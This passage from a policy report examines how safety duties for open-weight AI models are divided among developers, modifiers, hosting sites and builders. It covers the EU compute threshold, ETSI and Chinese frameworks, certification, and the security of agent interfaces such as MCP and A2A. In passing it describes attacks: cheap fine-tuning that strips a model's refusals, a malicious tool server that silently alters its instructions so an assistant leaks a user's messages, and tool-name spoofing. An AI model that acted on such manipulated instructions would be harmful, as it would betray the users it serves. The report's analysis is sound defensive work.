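The release conditions in a standard bind the developer that publishes the weights. After publication, other people adapt the model, host it, build products on it and use it, and most of them have no contract with the original developer. A committee has to decide what each of them must do and who checks that they have done it.

### Who controls what after release

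The invented model from the compute calculations has 50 billion active parameters and took 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In this example, its developer publishes the weights. A small firm fine-tunes them on medical text, a hosting site distributes both versions, a software company builds an assistant for hospitals, and doctors use it.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
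| Original developer | Its training records and test results; public derivatives, but not private use | Future versions, documentation and warnings, but not copies already downloaded |
| Modifier | The weights, its own data and its own tests | The weights, including the refusals trained into them |
| Hosting site | Uploaded files, download counts and complaints, but not how people use the model | Labels, access and whether the file stays on the site |
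| System builder | The product's inputs, outputs and logs | The choice of model, and the product's filters, data, tools and permissions |
| User | Their own requests and the answers | What they ask for and what they do with the answer |

The developer knows most about the training but sees none of the doctors' conversations. The software company can log them but may know almost nothing about the training data. One organisation can also have several roles. A hospital that downloads the weights, fine-tunes them and builds its own assistant is the modifier, the builder and the user.

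One principle is to give each duty to whoever controls the thing it concerns. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, argues for this in *Responsibility follows control* on his site, dri.es. He would make model developers responsible for testing and release decisions, distributors for a file's origin and integrity, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. For example, a model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the product's builders have allowed it to.

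Buytaert compares this with road safety. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet government standards, drivers need a licence, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then causes harm. The comparison shows why giving duties to a single actor is not enough. It is less helpful on enforcement, because regulators can find a carmaker or revoke a bar's licence, but someone who posts a modified model under a pseudonym may have no known address and no licence to revoke.

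### When control is shared or lost

Suppose the hospital assistant recommends a dangerous dose and a doctor follows the advice. The original developer knew that the model made arithmetic mistakes. The firm that fine-tuned it never tested dosages, and the software company left out a step for a pharmacist to approve each prescription. Any of them could have prevented the harm. The principle correctly gives all three a duty, but it doesn't determine how to divide the blame, which is left to courts and contracts.

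A standard can make duties easier to divide by requiring each actor to pass on the information the next one needs. The developer would report the arithmetic mistakes, the modifier would add its own test results and gaps, and the builder would record how it dealt with both. If someone later investigates the accident, the records would show who knew about the weakness.

The principle helps less when nobody has control any more. In a hypothetical case, an anonymous modifier removes a model's refusals and posts the result. The hosting site deletes it a week later, but by then people are sharing copies directly. The modifier has disappeared, the site has done what it can, and the original developer cannot recall the copies. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for such harmful modifications as unsettled. The original developer, at the moment of release, was the last identifiable organisation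 that could have prevented the outcome, so any effective duty has to apply before then.

Standards could also reward actors who avoid control. A developer could publish its weights and argue that it no longer controls anything. A hosting site could decide not to scan uploads so that it never learns about a malicious file. A committee should therefore base duties on the control an actor had or could reasonably have kept. What is reasonable would depend on the actor's resources, since a large company can monitor reports about its model every day and a volunteer may not be able to.

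### The EU's one-third rule

The EU decides whether a modifier has provider duties mainly by how much compute the modification used. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) and the Commission's own FAQ. Tse and colleagues still describe the "significant change" test in a framework that cites a document from as late as September 2026.

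For the invented model, the line is:

4.5 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

If the medical firm fine-tunes all the weights on a billion tokens, the usual formula gives:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 3 × 10^20 FLOP

That is one five-thousandth of the threshold. The firm would have to train on five trillion tokens to reach it, a third as many as the original developer used.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute. Training with three passes over 300 examples of 500 tokens each needs about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the threshold. Under this test, stripping out the safeguards may therefore not create any provider duties, while a large, harmless retraining for weather reports in 40 languages might.

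The wording of the guidelines is broader than the one-third threshold. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission assesses significant changes case by case, so the AI Office could try to argue that removing the refusals changed a model's systemic risk. That would be difficult to argue for the invented model, which is already below the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission's FAQ also says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed one third. A firm that relied on the FAQ would reasonably conclude that it had no such duties.

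If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the line is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to the law firm Freshfields. For the invented model, this lowers the line by a factor of 45, from 1.5 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create extra duties for the people who build on its model. The fine-tuning in the example would still use only about 1/110 of the compute needed to reach the lower line.

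The draft guidelines had set a lower threshold for everyone, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The medical firm would have reached it with ten billion tokens. The final threshold for the invented model is 500 times higher.

But a lower threshold would do little about missing safeguards. When a modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model becomes a provider, its duties cover only the modification. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it must document the additional training, summarise the new data and have a copyright policy for that data. These duties don't require it to test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Only a modifier of a model with systemic risk takes on the full set of safety duties, including notifying the Commission.

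The rule also seems to leave a gap when several firms modify a model in turn. If five firms each add training worth 20% of the original compute, they have together used as much as the original developer, but none has passed the one-third threshold. Orrick notes that the threshold applies only to anyone other than the original developer. If the original developer had done the same five rounds of training, they would all have counted as part of one model, with one responsible provider.

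The Commission has a sound reason for setting a high threshold. Thousands of people fine-tune models, mostly for harmless purposes, and full provider duties would stop many of them. A technical standard could add a much smaller duty based on the effect of the change. Anyone who publishes a derivative would run a short refusal test on both the parent and the new version and report the two scores. If the parent refused 96 of 100 dangerous requests and the derivative refused 12, users and hosting sites would know what had changed, however much training the change took. Malicious modifiers would ignore the duty, but careless ones would learn that they had damaged a safeguard.

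### How other instruments divide the work

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) assigns duties by role. A "Developer" is any business or individual that creates or adapts a model, so the medical firm counts as one after a single hour of fine-tuning. A "System Operator" embeds or maintains a model in its infrastructure, and a "Data Custodian" controls data permissions and integrity. The standard also defines end-users and affected entities, but it places almost all the requirements on the first three roles. Most of its 13 principles list the roles they primarily apply to.

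Several clauses fit open models well. Developers "shall" publish cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the files they release. Developers and operators "shall" re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, rather than rely only on the scores on a download page. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model "shall" be able to justify the choice, assess the risks and share the documentation with its users. If a developer finds a security threat it cannot fix, it has to tell the operators, who have to tell the users.

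Other clauses assume a continuing relationship between developer and operator. Developers have to notify operators of security updates, but the developer of a downloadable model usually doesn't know who the operators are. It can only publish a notice and hope they read it. The medical firm also can't install an update as it would a patch for ordinary software. If the original developer corrects its weights, the firm's version keeps the fault until the firm repeats its fine-tuning on the corrected model.

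ETSI acknowledges that some provisions for developers "are less applicable" to systems involving open-source models, but the standard doesn't identify which ones and refers readers to a separate guide. Different inspectors might therefore excuse developers from different clauses. The standard also has no separate role for hosting sites. It covers only cybersecurity, so a model could meet every clause and still give detailed advice on making a poison.

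The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software, sets duties for "open-source software stewards". These are legal entities, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source products intended for commercial use but do not sell them. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, where it is involved in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. These duties are much lighter than a manufacturer's, and the authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking them.

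It is unclear how far the steward role covers AI models. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, while the Linux Foundation's openness framework notes that weights are usually treated as data. A steward must also be a legal entity, so a pseudonymous volunteer cannot be one. But a committee could borrow the idea for popular open models. A "model steward" would keep a working contact address, receive reports of faults, publish warnings and sign each official version. Someone would still have to pay for this work, and many models would never have a steward.

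China's approach covers more of the chain but is less specific about individual actors. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has separate guidelines for developing models, deploying applications, operating them and using them, so a company can find its duties by looking at what it does, even if it has several of these roles.

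According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the government's role is mainly to improve rules and standards and to monitor risks. Companies have to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. Industry associations can circulate incident reports and write their own standards. An official from the internet regulator's data centre also identified gaps, including a lack of regular professional testing for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails.

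The framework's earlier version already reflected concern about open models. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) identified two growing worries, the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell people about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues attribute this advice to version 2.0 in their text but cite version 3.0 as the source. The advice at least includes the communities that distribute models, unlike the one-third rule and EN 304 223.

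### What hosting sites can do

A hosting site is often the only organisation that deals with both the developer and the people who download its model. Hugging Face already scans uploads for malicious code, displays model cards and links each derivative to the parent model that its maker names. It also lets developers "gate" a model, which requires people to share contact details or wait for approval before downloading it. These tools mostly depend on what the uploader chooses to disclose or restrict.

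Tse and colleagues see distribution platforms as the natural place for access controls once the developer no longer has any. They also point out a weakness, which is that restrictions on the use of an original model often do not survive when someone uploads a derivative. A standard for hosting sites could require them to:

- ask every uploader to name the parent model or state that there is none
- copy the parent's licence terms and safety warnings to the derivative's page
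- check that each file matches its published fingerprint or signature
- label models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed
- publish an address for reports and a deadline for responding to them
- warn the makers of derivatives when someone finds a serious flaw in the parent
- keep fingerprints of removed files and block identical uploads

The first six would mainly improve information, and a site could automate much of the work. Blocking re-uploads of removed files is less effective, because changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint. Sites could also search for similar weights, but this takes more computing power and may flag legitimate derivatives.

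Identity checks are more intrusive. They could be justified for a model that has reached a warning level and is available only to vetted researchers. For ordinary models, they would give the site a record of what millions of people download but do little to stop a determined person, who could get a copy from a friend or a less careful site. The Cyber Resilience Act is also cautious about hosting. According to its recitals, merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as putting it on the market.

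No site could run a full safety evaluation on every upload, but a site could run a quick refusal test on the most popular derivatives and check a random sample of the rest. If 100 of 5,000 derivatives made false claims about their safeguards, an inspector who tested 150 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, but would find only three on average. A random sample works well for estimating how common false claims are, but the site would still need complaints and targeted checks to find most of them.

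### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is the check that something meets a standard. Makers can check their own models cheaply and know them well, but they also want to sell or release them. Customers can test a model with their own data and in their own setting. A bank may have the staff and bargaining power for this, but a village clinic probably does not. An independent body has less direct interest in the result, but the maker usually pays its fee and may choose a more lenient competitor next time. Accreditation reduces this problem by having a national authority examine the assessors.

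The AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring. It has no equivalent procedure for general-purpose models, although the AI Office can request documents from their providers or conduct its own evaluations. For now, a certificate for a general-purpose model is therefore more useful in a contract than as proof of compliance with the Act.

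央广网 reports that an official Chinese research institute involved in TC260's framework described a system that combines self-assessment by companies, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. This division of work is sensible for open models. Every developer could run the basic tests, an independent body could examine the few models near the frontier, and occasional official checks would discourage both from reporting false results. The system would work only if the regulator could repeat the tests, which is easier with open weights than with a closed model.

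AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, recommends outside assessment when an institution lacks the competence, independence or evidence to do its own. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it says the assessment's conclusion should apply to a specific deployment and be updated as appropriate. The company sells services that depend on such assessments, so it benefits from the recommendation. But it is right to focus on the deployment, because the hospital assistant may be safe for drafting letters and dangerous for calculating doses with the same weights.

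The report needs to describe the modifications and tools that a worst-case evaluation requires, no matter who does the assessment. OpenAI adds that reports on frontier models increasingly need to disclose what resources the assessor had and how the results were checked.

### The Appia Foundation and reusable evidence

If every company in a chain repeated every test, they would duplicate most of the work. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June to reduce this duplication. Appia plans to publish free specifications that turn broad standards, such as those from ISO and IEC, into criteria an assessor can check. One layer of the specifications will contain requirements and guidance, and another will help assessors test against them.

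The specifications will come in modules, and each organisation will use only those that fit its role. When a developer shows that its model meets a module, it passes the evidence to the companies that build on the model. The software company in the hospital example could reuse the developer's evidence about training data and spend its own budget testing the pharmacist's approval step. OpenAI, which helped found Appia, hopes that a shared technical language will also let national institutions trust each other's work.

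The Linux Foundation lists 13 initial members. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI develop models. Siemens, Schneider Electric, Mitsubishi Electric and Omron make industrial equipment, Ericsson builds mobile networks, Arm designs chips and Mastercard processes payments. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia helps companies comply with AI rules, and Armilla AI works in AI insurance. This mix should help produce evidence that customers and insurers can use. But the list does not include Hugging Face or any consumer group, trade union or association of volunteer developers. The specifications could easily suit companies that exchange evidence under contracts, although many open models pass between people who have never been in contact.

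Reusable evidence is also hard to reconcile with EN 304 223, which requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations before they use a released model. Both approaches can work if the specifications distinguish records from test results. Tests of how the model behaves need repeating, at least after someone has changed it, but there is no need to redo the record of where the training data came from at every step.

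### What a certificate says about a derivative

A certificate for the original model does not cover the medical firm's version, which has different weights, but some of the evidence behind the certificate is still useful.

| Evidence about the original | Value for a fine-tuned version |
|---|---|
| Record of training data | Still accurate for the original training; the modifier adds the new data |
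| Capability scores | A rough guide; repeat the tests that matter for the product |
| Refusal tests | No longer reliable |
| Worst-case evaluation | Partly valid if the change resembles the attacks tested |
| Certificate for the developer's management system | Says nothing about the modifier |

Worst-case evaluation results are more likely than ordinary test results to hold after a model is modified, because the assessor has already modified the model to try to make it dangerous. If the original model stayed well below a dangerous level after $1 million of hostile training, a small firm's fine-tuning on hospital discharge letters is unlikely to take it over that level. The result is less reassuring if the firm adds specialised data that the assessor never tried, such as a private virology collection.

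Tse and colleagues recommend re-testing the affected parts whenever the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. A material change is also a better trigger for a certificate to lapse than the one-third rule, although the committee would have to define "material". ETSI says only that developers "should" treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, so a developer can skip this and still conform.

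None of this works unless the buyer can tell which model it has. Comparing fingerprints helps, but an attacker who replaces the file on a download page may be able to replace the fingerprint next to it. A digital signature makes this harder. The developer signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker changes the file, the check fails. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, released a free tool for signing models.

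The signature proves that the holder of the key approved this exact file, not that the file is safe. Someone who removes a model's refusals can sign the result too. The buyer also has to know whose key it is. If the key is stolen, the thief can sign files as the developer until the developer cancels it.

A component list adds the model's history. Software companies already use such lists, called software bills of materials, to find products that contain faulty code. A list for the medical model would name the parent and its fingerprint, the new training data, any other model merged into it, and the software needed to run it. SPDX, a common format for these lists, has had fields for AI models and datasets since 2024. If a researcher found a hidden backdoor in the original model, the hospital could search its lists and learn that its assistant was probably affected.

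The record breaks as soon as one person leaves out the parent. If nine out of ten modifiers name it correctly, the chance that a model has a complete history after four rounds of modification is:

0.9^4 ≈ 66%

Tse and colleagues describe methods that can fill some of the gaps, such as inferring a model's parent from its weights or hiding a watermark in them. A skilled person can defeat both methods, so they are more useful for finding careless omissions than for tracing someone who wants to hide.

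### Signs of an empty certificate

A certificate can be genuine and still tell a buyer almost nothing. Several signs suggest this:

- It names a company or a family of models but no version or fingerprint. The developer may have replaced the tested file months ago.
- It names a standard but not the edition, the clauses or the passing score. "Tested under" a method standard may mean only that someone ran the test.
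- The scope leaves out the risk that matters. A certificate for a company's management system says nothing about dosage errors.
- It has no expiry date, and no change to the model would end it.
- The assessor saw only the developer's summary, or tested through a website when the buyer will download the weights.
- The report gives no failed tests, uncertainty or untried attacks.
- The assessor is not accredited, belongs to the developer or gets a larger fee if the model passes.
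- Nobody can look up the certificate or find out whether the assessor has withdrawn it.

These problems are not equally serious. A volunteer's self-assessment has no accredited assessor, but it can be more informative than an expensive certificate if it identifies the file, includes the test and reports what went wrong. Anyone with the weights can then repeat the test. A buyer checking a downloaded model should start by comparing its fingerprint with the one on the certificate. This takes a few minutes, and a mismatch means the certificate is for a different file.

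## Standardising the interfaces of open AI platforms

The hospital can use a matching fingerprint to confirm which model it has, but the harm an assistant can do also depends on the systems it can reach. An assistant that only writes text might suggest a wrong dose, while one with access to the pharmacy's ordering system could order it. Interface standards govern how models, tools and agents from different companies connect.

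### How the Model Context Protocol works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to outside tools and data. Its *Specification* (2025) distinguishes three roles. The host is the application the user sees, such as the hospital assistant. A client is a connector inside the host, and a server is a service that offers tools, such as the hospital's appointment system.

Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to book a follow-up appointment. Under the current version, dated 28 July 2026, the exchange runs roughly as follows, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

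1. The client asks the appointment server for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns the list. Each entry has a name, such as "book_appointment", usually with a description in ordinary language, and a schema that states what information the tool needs and in what form.
3. The host gives the model this list along with the doctor's request. The model chooses a tool and writes the inputs, such as the patient's number and a date.
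4. The host should show the doctor these inputs and ask for confirmation.
5. The client sends the server the tool's name and the inputs.
6. The server checks the inputs, runs the tool and returns the result, which the host passes to the model. If the date is in the past, the server returns an explanation so that the model can correct the date and try again.

If the server needs more information to finish a call, it returns a question, such as whether to delete three files, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer.

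The server can also require the doctor to sign in first. As Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) explains, the server rejects the client's first request and points the client to a sign-in service, where the doctor signs in and approves certain permissions. The client receives an access token, a digital pass that it attaches to every later request. If the token allows the assistant to read the calendar but not change it, the server can refuse the booking and name the missing permission, which the client can ask the doctor to grant.

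In this exchange, the model never contacts the server directly. The host and the server can each stop a call, regardless of the model's output.

### Agents that call other agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers communication between agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Google published it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its address and how callers must sign in. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. The receiving agent can then open a task, report its progress, ask for more information and return the finished work.

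The hospital assistant might use MCP to look up a patient's treatment plan and A2A to ask an insurer's agent whether the policy covers it. The insurer doesn't have to reveal its agent's model, tools or reasoning. That protects the insurer's business secrets and lets each company change its own system freely. But it also limits what the doctor can approve, because the doctor can agree to send the patient's details but may not know which tools the insurer's agent will use on them.

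A2A also lets a company sign its agent card, so that a caller can check who published it. As with a signed model file, the signature doesn't show that the agent is competent or honest.

### Who maintains the interfaces

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched on 9 December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the other founding projects were OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project, and Block's Goose, an open-source agent framework. A2A was not among the founding projects.

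The foundation's largest funders have guaranteed seats on its governing board. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* gives the price of Platinum membership as $350,000 for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and the limit as eight members. NinjaTech AI, a member company, lists the eight as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect a representative to a shared seat. Non-profits, universities and government bodies can join for free as Associates but cannot vote.

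The eight companies also supply every member of the technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley, who works for Amazon Web Services and chairs the board, presents the foundation as a way to keep a few companies from having proprietary control of important technologies. The structure prevents any one company from controlling them, and anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings. But the eight companies with guaranteed seats are still only a few, and most of them sell products that would become less convenient if MCP required more sign-ins and approvals.

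The Agentic AI Foundation has grown from 146 member organisations in February 2026 to 190, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*. The new Associates include Consumer Reports, which can take part in the foundation's technical work but cannot vote on its direction. Changes to MCP go through public written proposals on a software development site, so a volunteer can criticise a clause without buying a membership.

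The US government has taken a supporting role. In February 2026, NIST's centre for AI standards, CAISI, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the work covers supporting industry-led standards, helping communities maintain open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. NIST began with two consultations, one on security and one on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. It also planned listening sessions on what prevents particular sectors from adopting AI.

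Although the initiative began without binding rules or a competing protocol, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to take part early because the resulting standards may influence procurement and supervision. A bank might then have to follow a voluntary specification to win a public contract.

### Five safety functions

An interface can carry information and controls that make an agent easier to supervise. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations, much as formal standards use "shall" and "should". Its July 2026 version leaves many of the controls for supervising agents to whoever builds the host or server.

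| Function | What MCP requires | What it leaves to the implementer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A server that uses MCP's sign-in rules must accept only tokens issued for it | Whether to require sign-in at all; clients should state their names |
| Limited permissions | Servers must have "proper access controls", check inputs and limit how often clients call tools | What counts as proper; clients should request only the permissions they need |
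| Logs | No audit log | Clients should record tool use for audit |
| Human approval | No confirmation before a call | A person should always be able to refuse a call |
| Revocation | Where sign-in applies, servers must reject expired or invalid tokens | How long tokens last and how quickly a withdrawal takes effect |

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) reviews these gaps and concludes that the protocol spread faster than its security model developed. The review covers the version before the July revision, which tightened some sign-in rules but kept sign-in optional.

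Many of the implementations the NSA describes have no sign-in, so the server cannot tell whose data to return. Names are also unreliable. In one attack, someone publishes a malicious tool under a name similar to that of a trusted tool, and the host loads the wrong one. According to the July version, even server names may not be unique. Sign-in helps with this, but *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that the trust relationships can cross several organisations. Each organisation must know which sign-in service to trust.

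A token also doesn't prove which model wrote a request. If someone replaces the hospital's tested model with a derivative that no longer refuses dangerous requests, the appointment server may receive the same valid token as before. MCP could add a field for the model's fingerprint. That would help an honest operator trace faults, but a dishonest one could copy the fingerprint of a safer model.

Permissions fail when they are too broad. The NSA describes tools that received access to all of a user's projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A malicious tool could read private code and publish it in a public project. Separate permissions for each project would have limited the damage. MCP lets servers define permissions that narrow, but developers have to design them, and those in a hurry may prefer a single permission for everything.

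Logs matter most after an accident. If the assistant books the wrong patient, the hospital needs to know what request the model sent, who approved it and what the server did. The NSA found that many implementations keep minimal logs or none, and recommends recording the exact inputs and the identities involved. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the July revision standardises labels that let separate systems link their records of the same call. This should make investigations easier, but the labels are useless if one of the systems kept no record. Detailed logs of medical requests also contain medical information, so the hospital has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

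A host can conform to MCP without letting a person refuse tool calls. The November 2025 specification states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the same document defines only words in capitals as binding. It also states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles. The current rules for tools recommend, but do not require, that a person be able to refuse calls.

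Approval can also go out of date. In a demonstration that the NSA describes, researchers connected an assistant to WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The server presented a harmless tool at installation, then changed its instructions after the second use, which led the assistant to expose the user's messages without notice or approval. A standard could require the host to fingerprint each tool's description and ask for approval again whenever it changes. That would detect this attack, but not one where the server keeps the description and changes what the tool does.

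Asking about every call would not work well either. If an agent makes 300 calls a day and a person spends ten seconds checking each one, the checks take 50 minutes, and the person will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. A host could instead ask only about calls that spend money, delete data or send it outside the organisation. MCP requires clients to treat a tool's own labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so the hospital would have to classify the tools itself.

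Access through an interface is easier to revoke than downloaded weights, because the owner of a server can withdraw a model's access to it. How quickly access ends depends on the design. Suppose that tokens last 24 hours and the appointment server checks only each token's signature and expiry time. If the hospital closes a doctor's account at nine in the morning, an assistant with a token issued a minute earlier can keep using the server for almost a full day. With ten-minute tokens, access would end by about ten past nine, provided the sign-in service also refused to renew them. The NSA criticises MCP for not setting requirements on how to renew and withdraw tokens.

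### Less lock-in, and easier access for every model

Without a common interface, developers have to build a separate connection for each pair of application and tool. For 20 applications and 50 tools, that could mean:

20 × 50 = 1,000 connections

With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs to support it only once:

20 + 50 = 70 implementations

The saving also reduces lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier. If the hospital's host supports several models, the hospital can replace a closed model with an open one and keep its connections to the calendar, laboratory and pharmacy. It still has to test the new model, which may misread a tool's description or choose the wrong tool.

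Standard interfaces also make oversight tools easier to reuse. One program could record calls from every assistant in the hospital, block certain tools and raise an alarm about unusual activity. The July version makes this simpler by putting the type of request and the tool's name where network equipment can read them without opening the whole message. Servers must reject a request if these labels do not match its contents. According to the NSA, security programs designed for MCP are still limited and immature, so part of this benefit is still to come.

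A common interface also makes it easier for people who want to cause harm to connect models to tools. Someone who downloads a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests can connect it to thousands of existing tools with little programming. Most of those tools are harmless, and a skilled attacker could have built the connections anyway. The interface makes more difference to less skilled people, who now need only an ordinary host program. This is a reason to put strong controls on servers that move money or handle dangerous materials, but it is a weak reason to oppose a common interface for low-risk tools such as calendars.

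Wide use of an interface can also make its early design hard to change. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the software kits developers use to build MCP clients and servers recently passed 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads include automatic reinstallations, so the number of developers is much smaller. Even so, making sign-in compulsory now would break every server that works without it.

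The July revision is evidence that large changes remain possible. Earlier versions could tie a client to one machine for a whole session, which made large services difficult to run. The new version lets any machine answer any request. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* describes the work this created for companies that had built on the old design. A server may also now give the client an identifier for unfinished work and receive it back later, which creates a new security task. The security company Akamai warns that servers must check these identifiers before trusting them. On a server without sign-in, anyone who guessed another user's identifier might be able to use it.

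The maintainers do not intend to make breaking changes routinely. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) introduces a minimum of twelve months between announcing a feature's removal and removing it. This protects small developers, who cannot rewrite their software every few months, but an insecure feature may stay in use for a year after the decision to replace it. A committee could allow a shorter period for security faults.

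The maintainers also tighten some rules in stages. Sign-in services should now include their name in their responses, which helps a client detect when an attacker has substituted a different service. Clients must already check the name when it is present, and the maintainers expect to make including it compulsory in a later version. This gives developers time to prepare while allowing the maintainers to correct the first version's mistakes in later ones.

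### What compatibility can enforce

Interface standards can influence developers who are not registered with any regulator. Suppose an anonymous volunteer publishes a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for searching medical papers. If the server returns its list of tools in the wrong format, ordinary MCP clients cannot use it. The volunteer follows the format to get users, so no inspector or contract is needed to enforce it. This incentive is strong because ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have adopted MCP, according to a list from Anthropic cited in TechInformed's *NSA Warns Enterprises Over Security Gaps in AI Agent Protocol*.

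The need for compatibility enforces only the clauses of a standard that the other system can check. For example, a server can refuse requests without a valid token, so a client must obtain one to use the server. But the server cannot detect whether the client keeps a log. It also cannot distinguish a doctor's confirmation of a prescription from an automatic "yes" sent by the host.

A committee that wants a safety clause to bind anonymous developers should therefore let the other side verify compliance wherever possible. For risky prescriptions, the pharmacy's server could send the doctor to an approval page controlled by the hospital, and place the order only after the doctor signs in and confirms it, a step that a modified host could not skip. Signing in again would be a nuisance for routine refills, so the hospital might require it only for high doses and dangerous drugs.

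These controls do not change what the model has learned. A model that can explain how to make a poison can do so in plain text without calling a tool. If its user gives it a command line, it can also bypass MCP by writing its own program to contact a website. The hospital can limit orders that arrive through the pharmacy's interface, but it still has to secure the pharmacy system against agents that try to gain access another way.

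## What standards cannot control

The pharmacy's server can refuse an order because the assistant has to connect to it. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer and uses it only to generate text, no other system can refuse the request. Standards influence people who want a certificate, a customer or a connection, but have little effect on anyone else.

### Copies that nobody can recall

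A developer cannot recall published weights the way a manufacturer recalls cars. The manufacturer can trace owners through registration records, and owners usually want the repair. Z.AI cannot know everyone who has a copy of GLM-5.3, and people who removed the model's refusals do not want them restored.

A standard can require a public warning and a list of the affected files. These help a hospital check whether its AI assistant has the fault, but they have no effect on a copy whose owner wants to keep the fault.

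### Developers who stay away

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

The list of signatories did not include Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI, which have released many of the leading open-weight models. Google, Mistral and OpenAI have also published weights and did sign, so openness alone does not explain the absences.

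A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the AI Act, but it loses the simpler way of showing compliance and some legal certainty. This is a useful incentive to sign for a company that must show it meets many duties, but a weak one for an open-weight developer below the systemic-risk threshold, which mostly needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content.

Companies that adopt a voluntary practice may still apply it as they please. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, gives the example of Meta, which disclosed the pre-training data in the model card for its first LLaMA model but not for Llama 2. Gupta concludes that companies will follow such practices consistently only if the law requires it.

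### Use that leaves no trace

A regulator can ask a hosted service for its logs, but a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines may be the only one that knows it is using the model.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, relying partly on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic OpenRouter handled, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes the committees' warning that such data could "drastically understate" total use, because models run on private hardware do not appear in OpenRouter's billing records.

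The committees had to ask the companies to learn more. They began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). When they reported in November, they had detailed accounts of three companies. They found, among other things, that Anysphere had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which few Cursor users could have worked out from the product.

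The third company, the delivery service DoorDash, told the committees that it treats the model's outputs as untrusted, checks the files' fingerprints and uses several overlapping safeguards. A standard could describe these precautions and help other careful companies copy them. It would not influence someone who downloads a model to commit fraud, and nobody would know that they had ignored it.

### Choices that belong to governments

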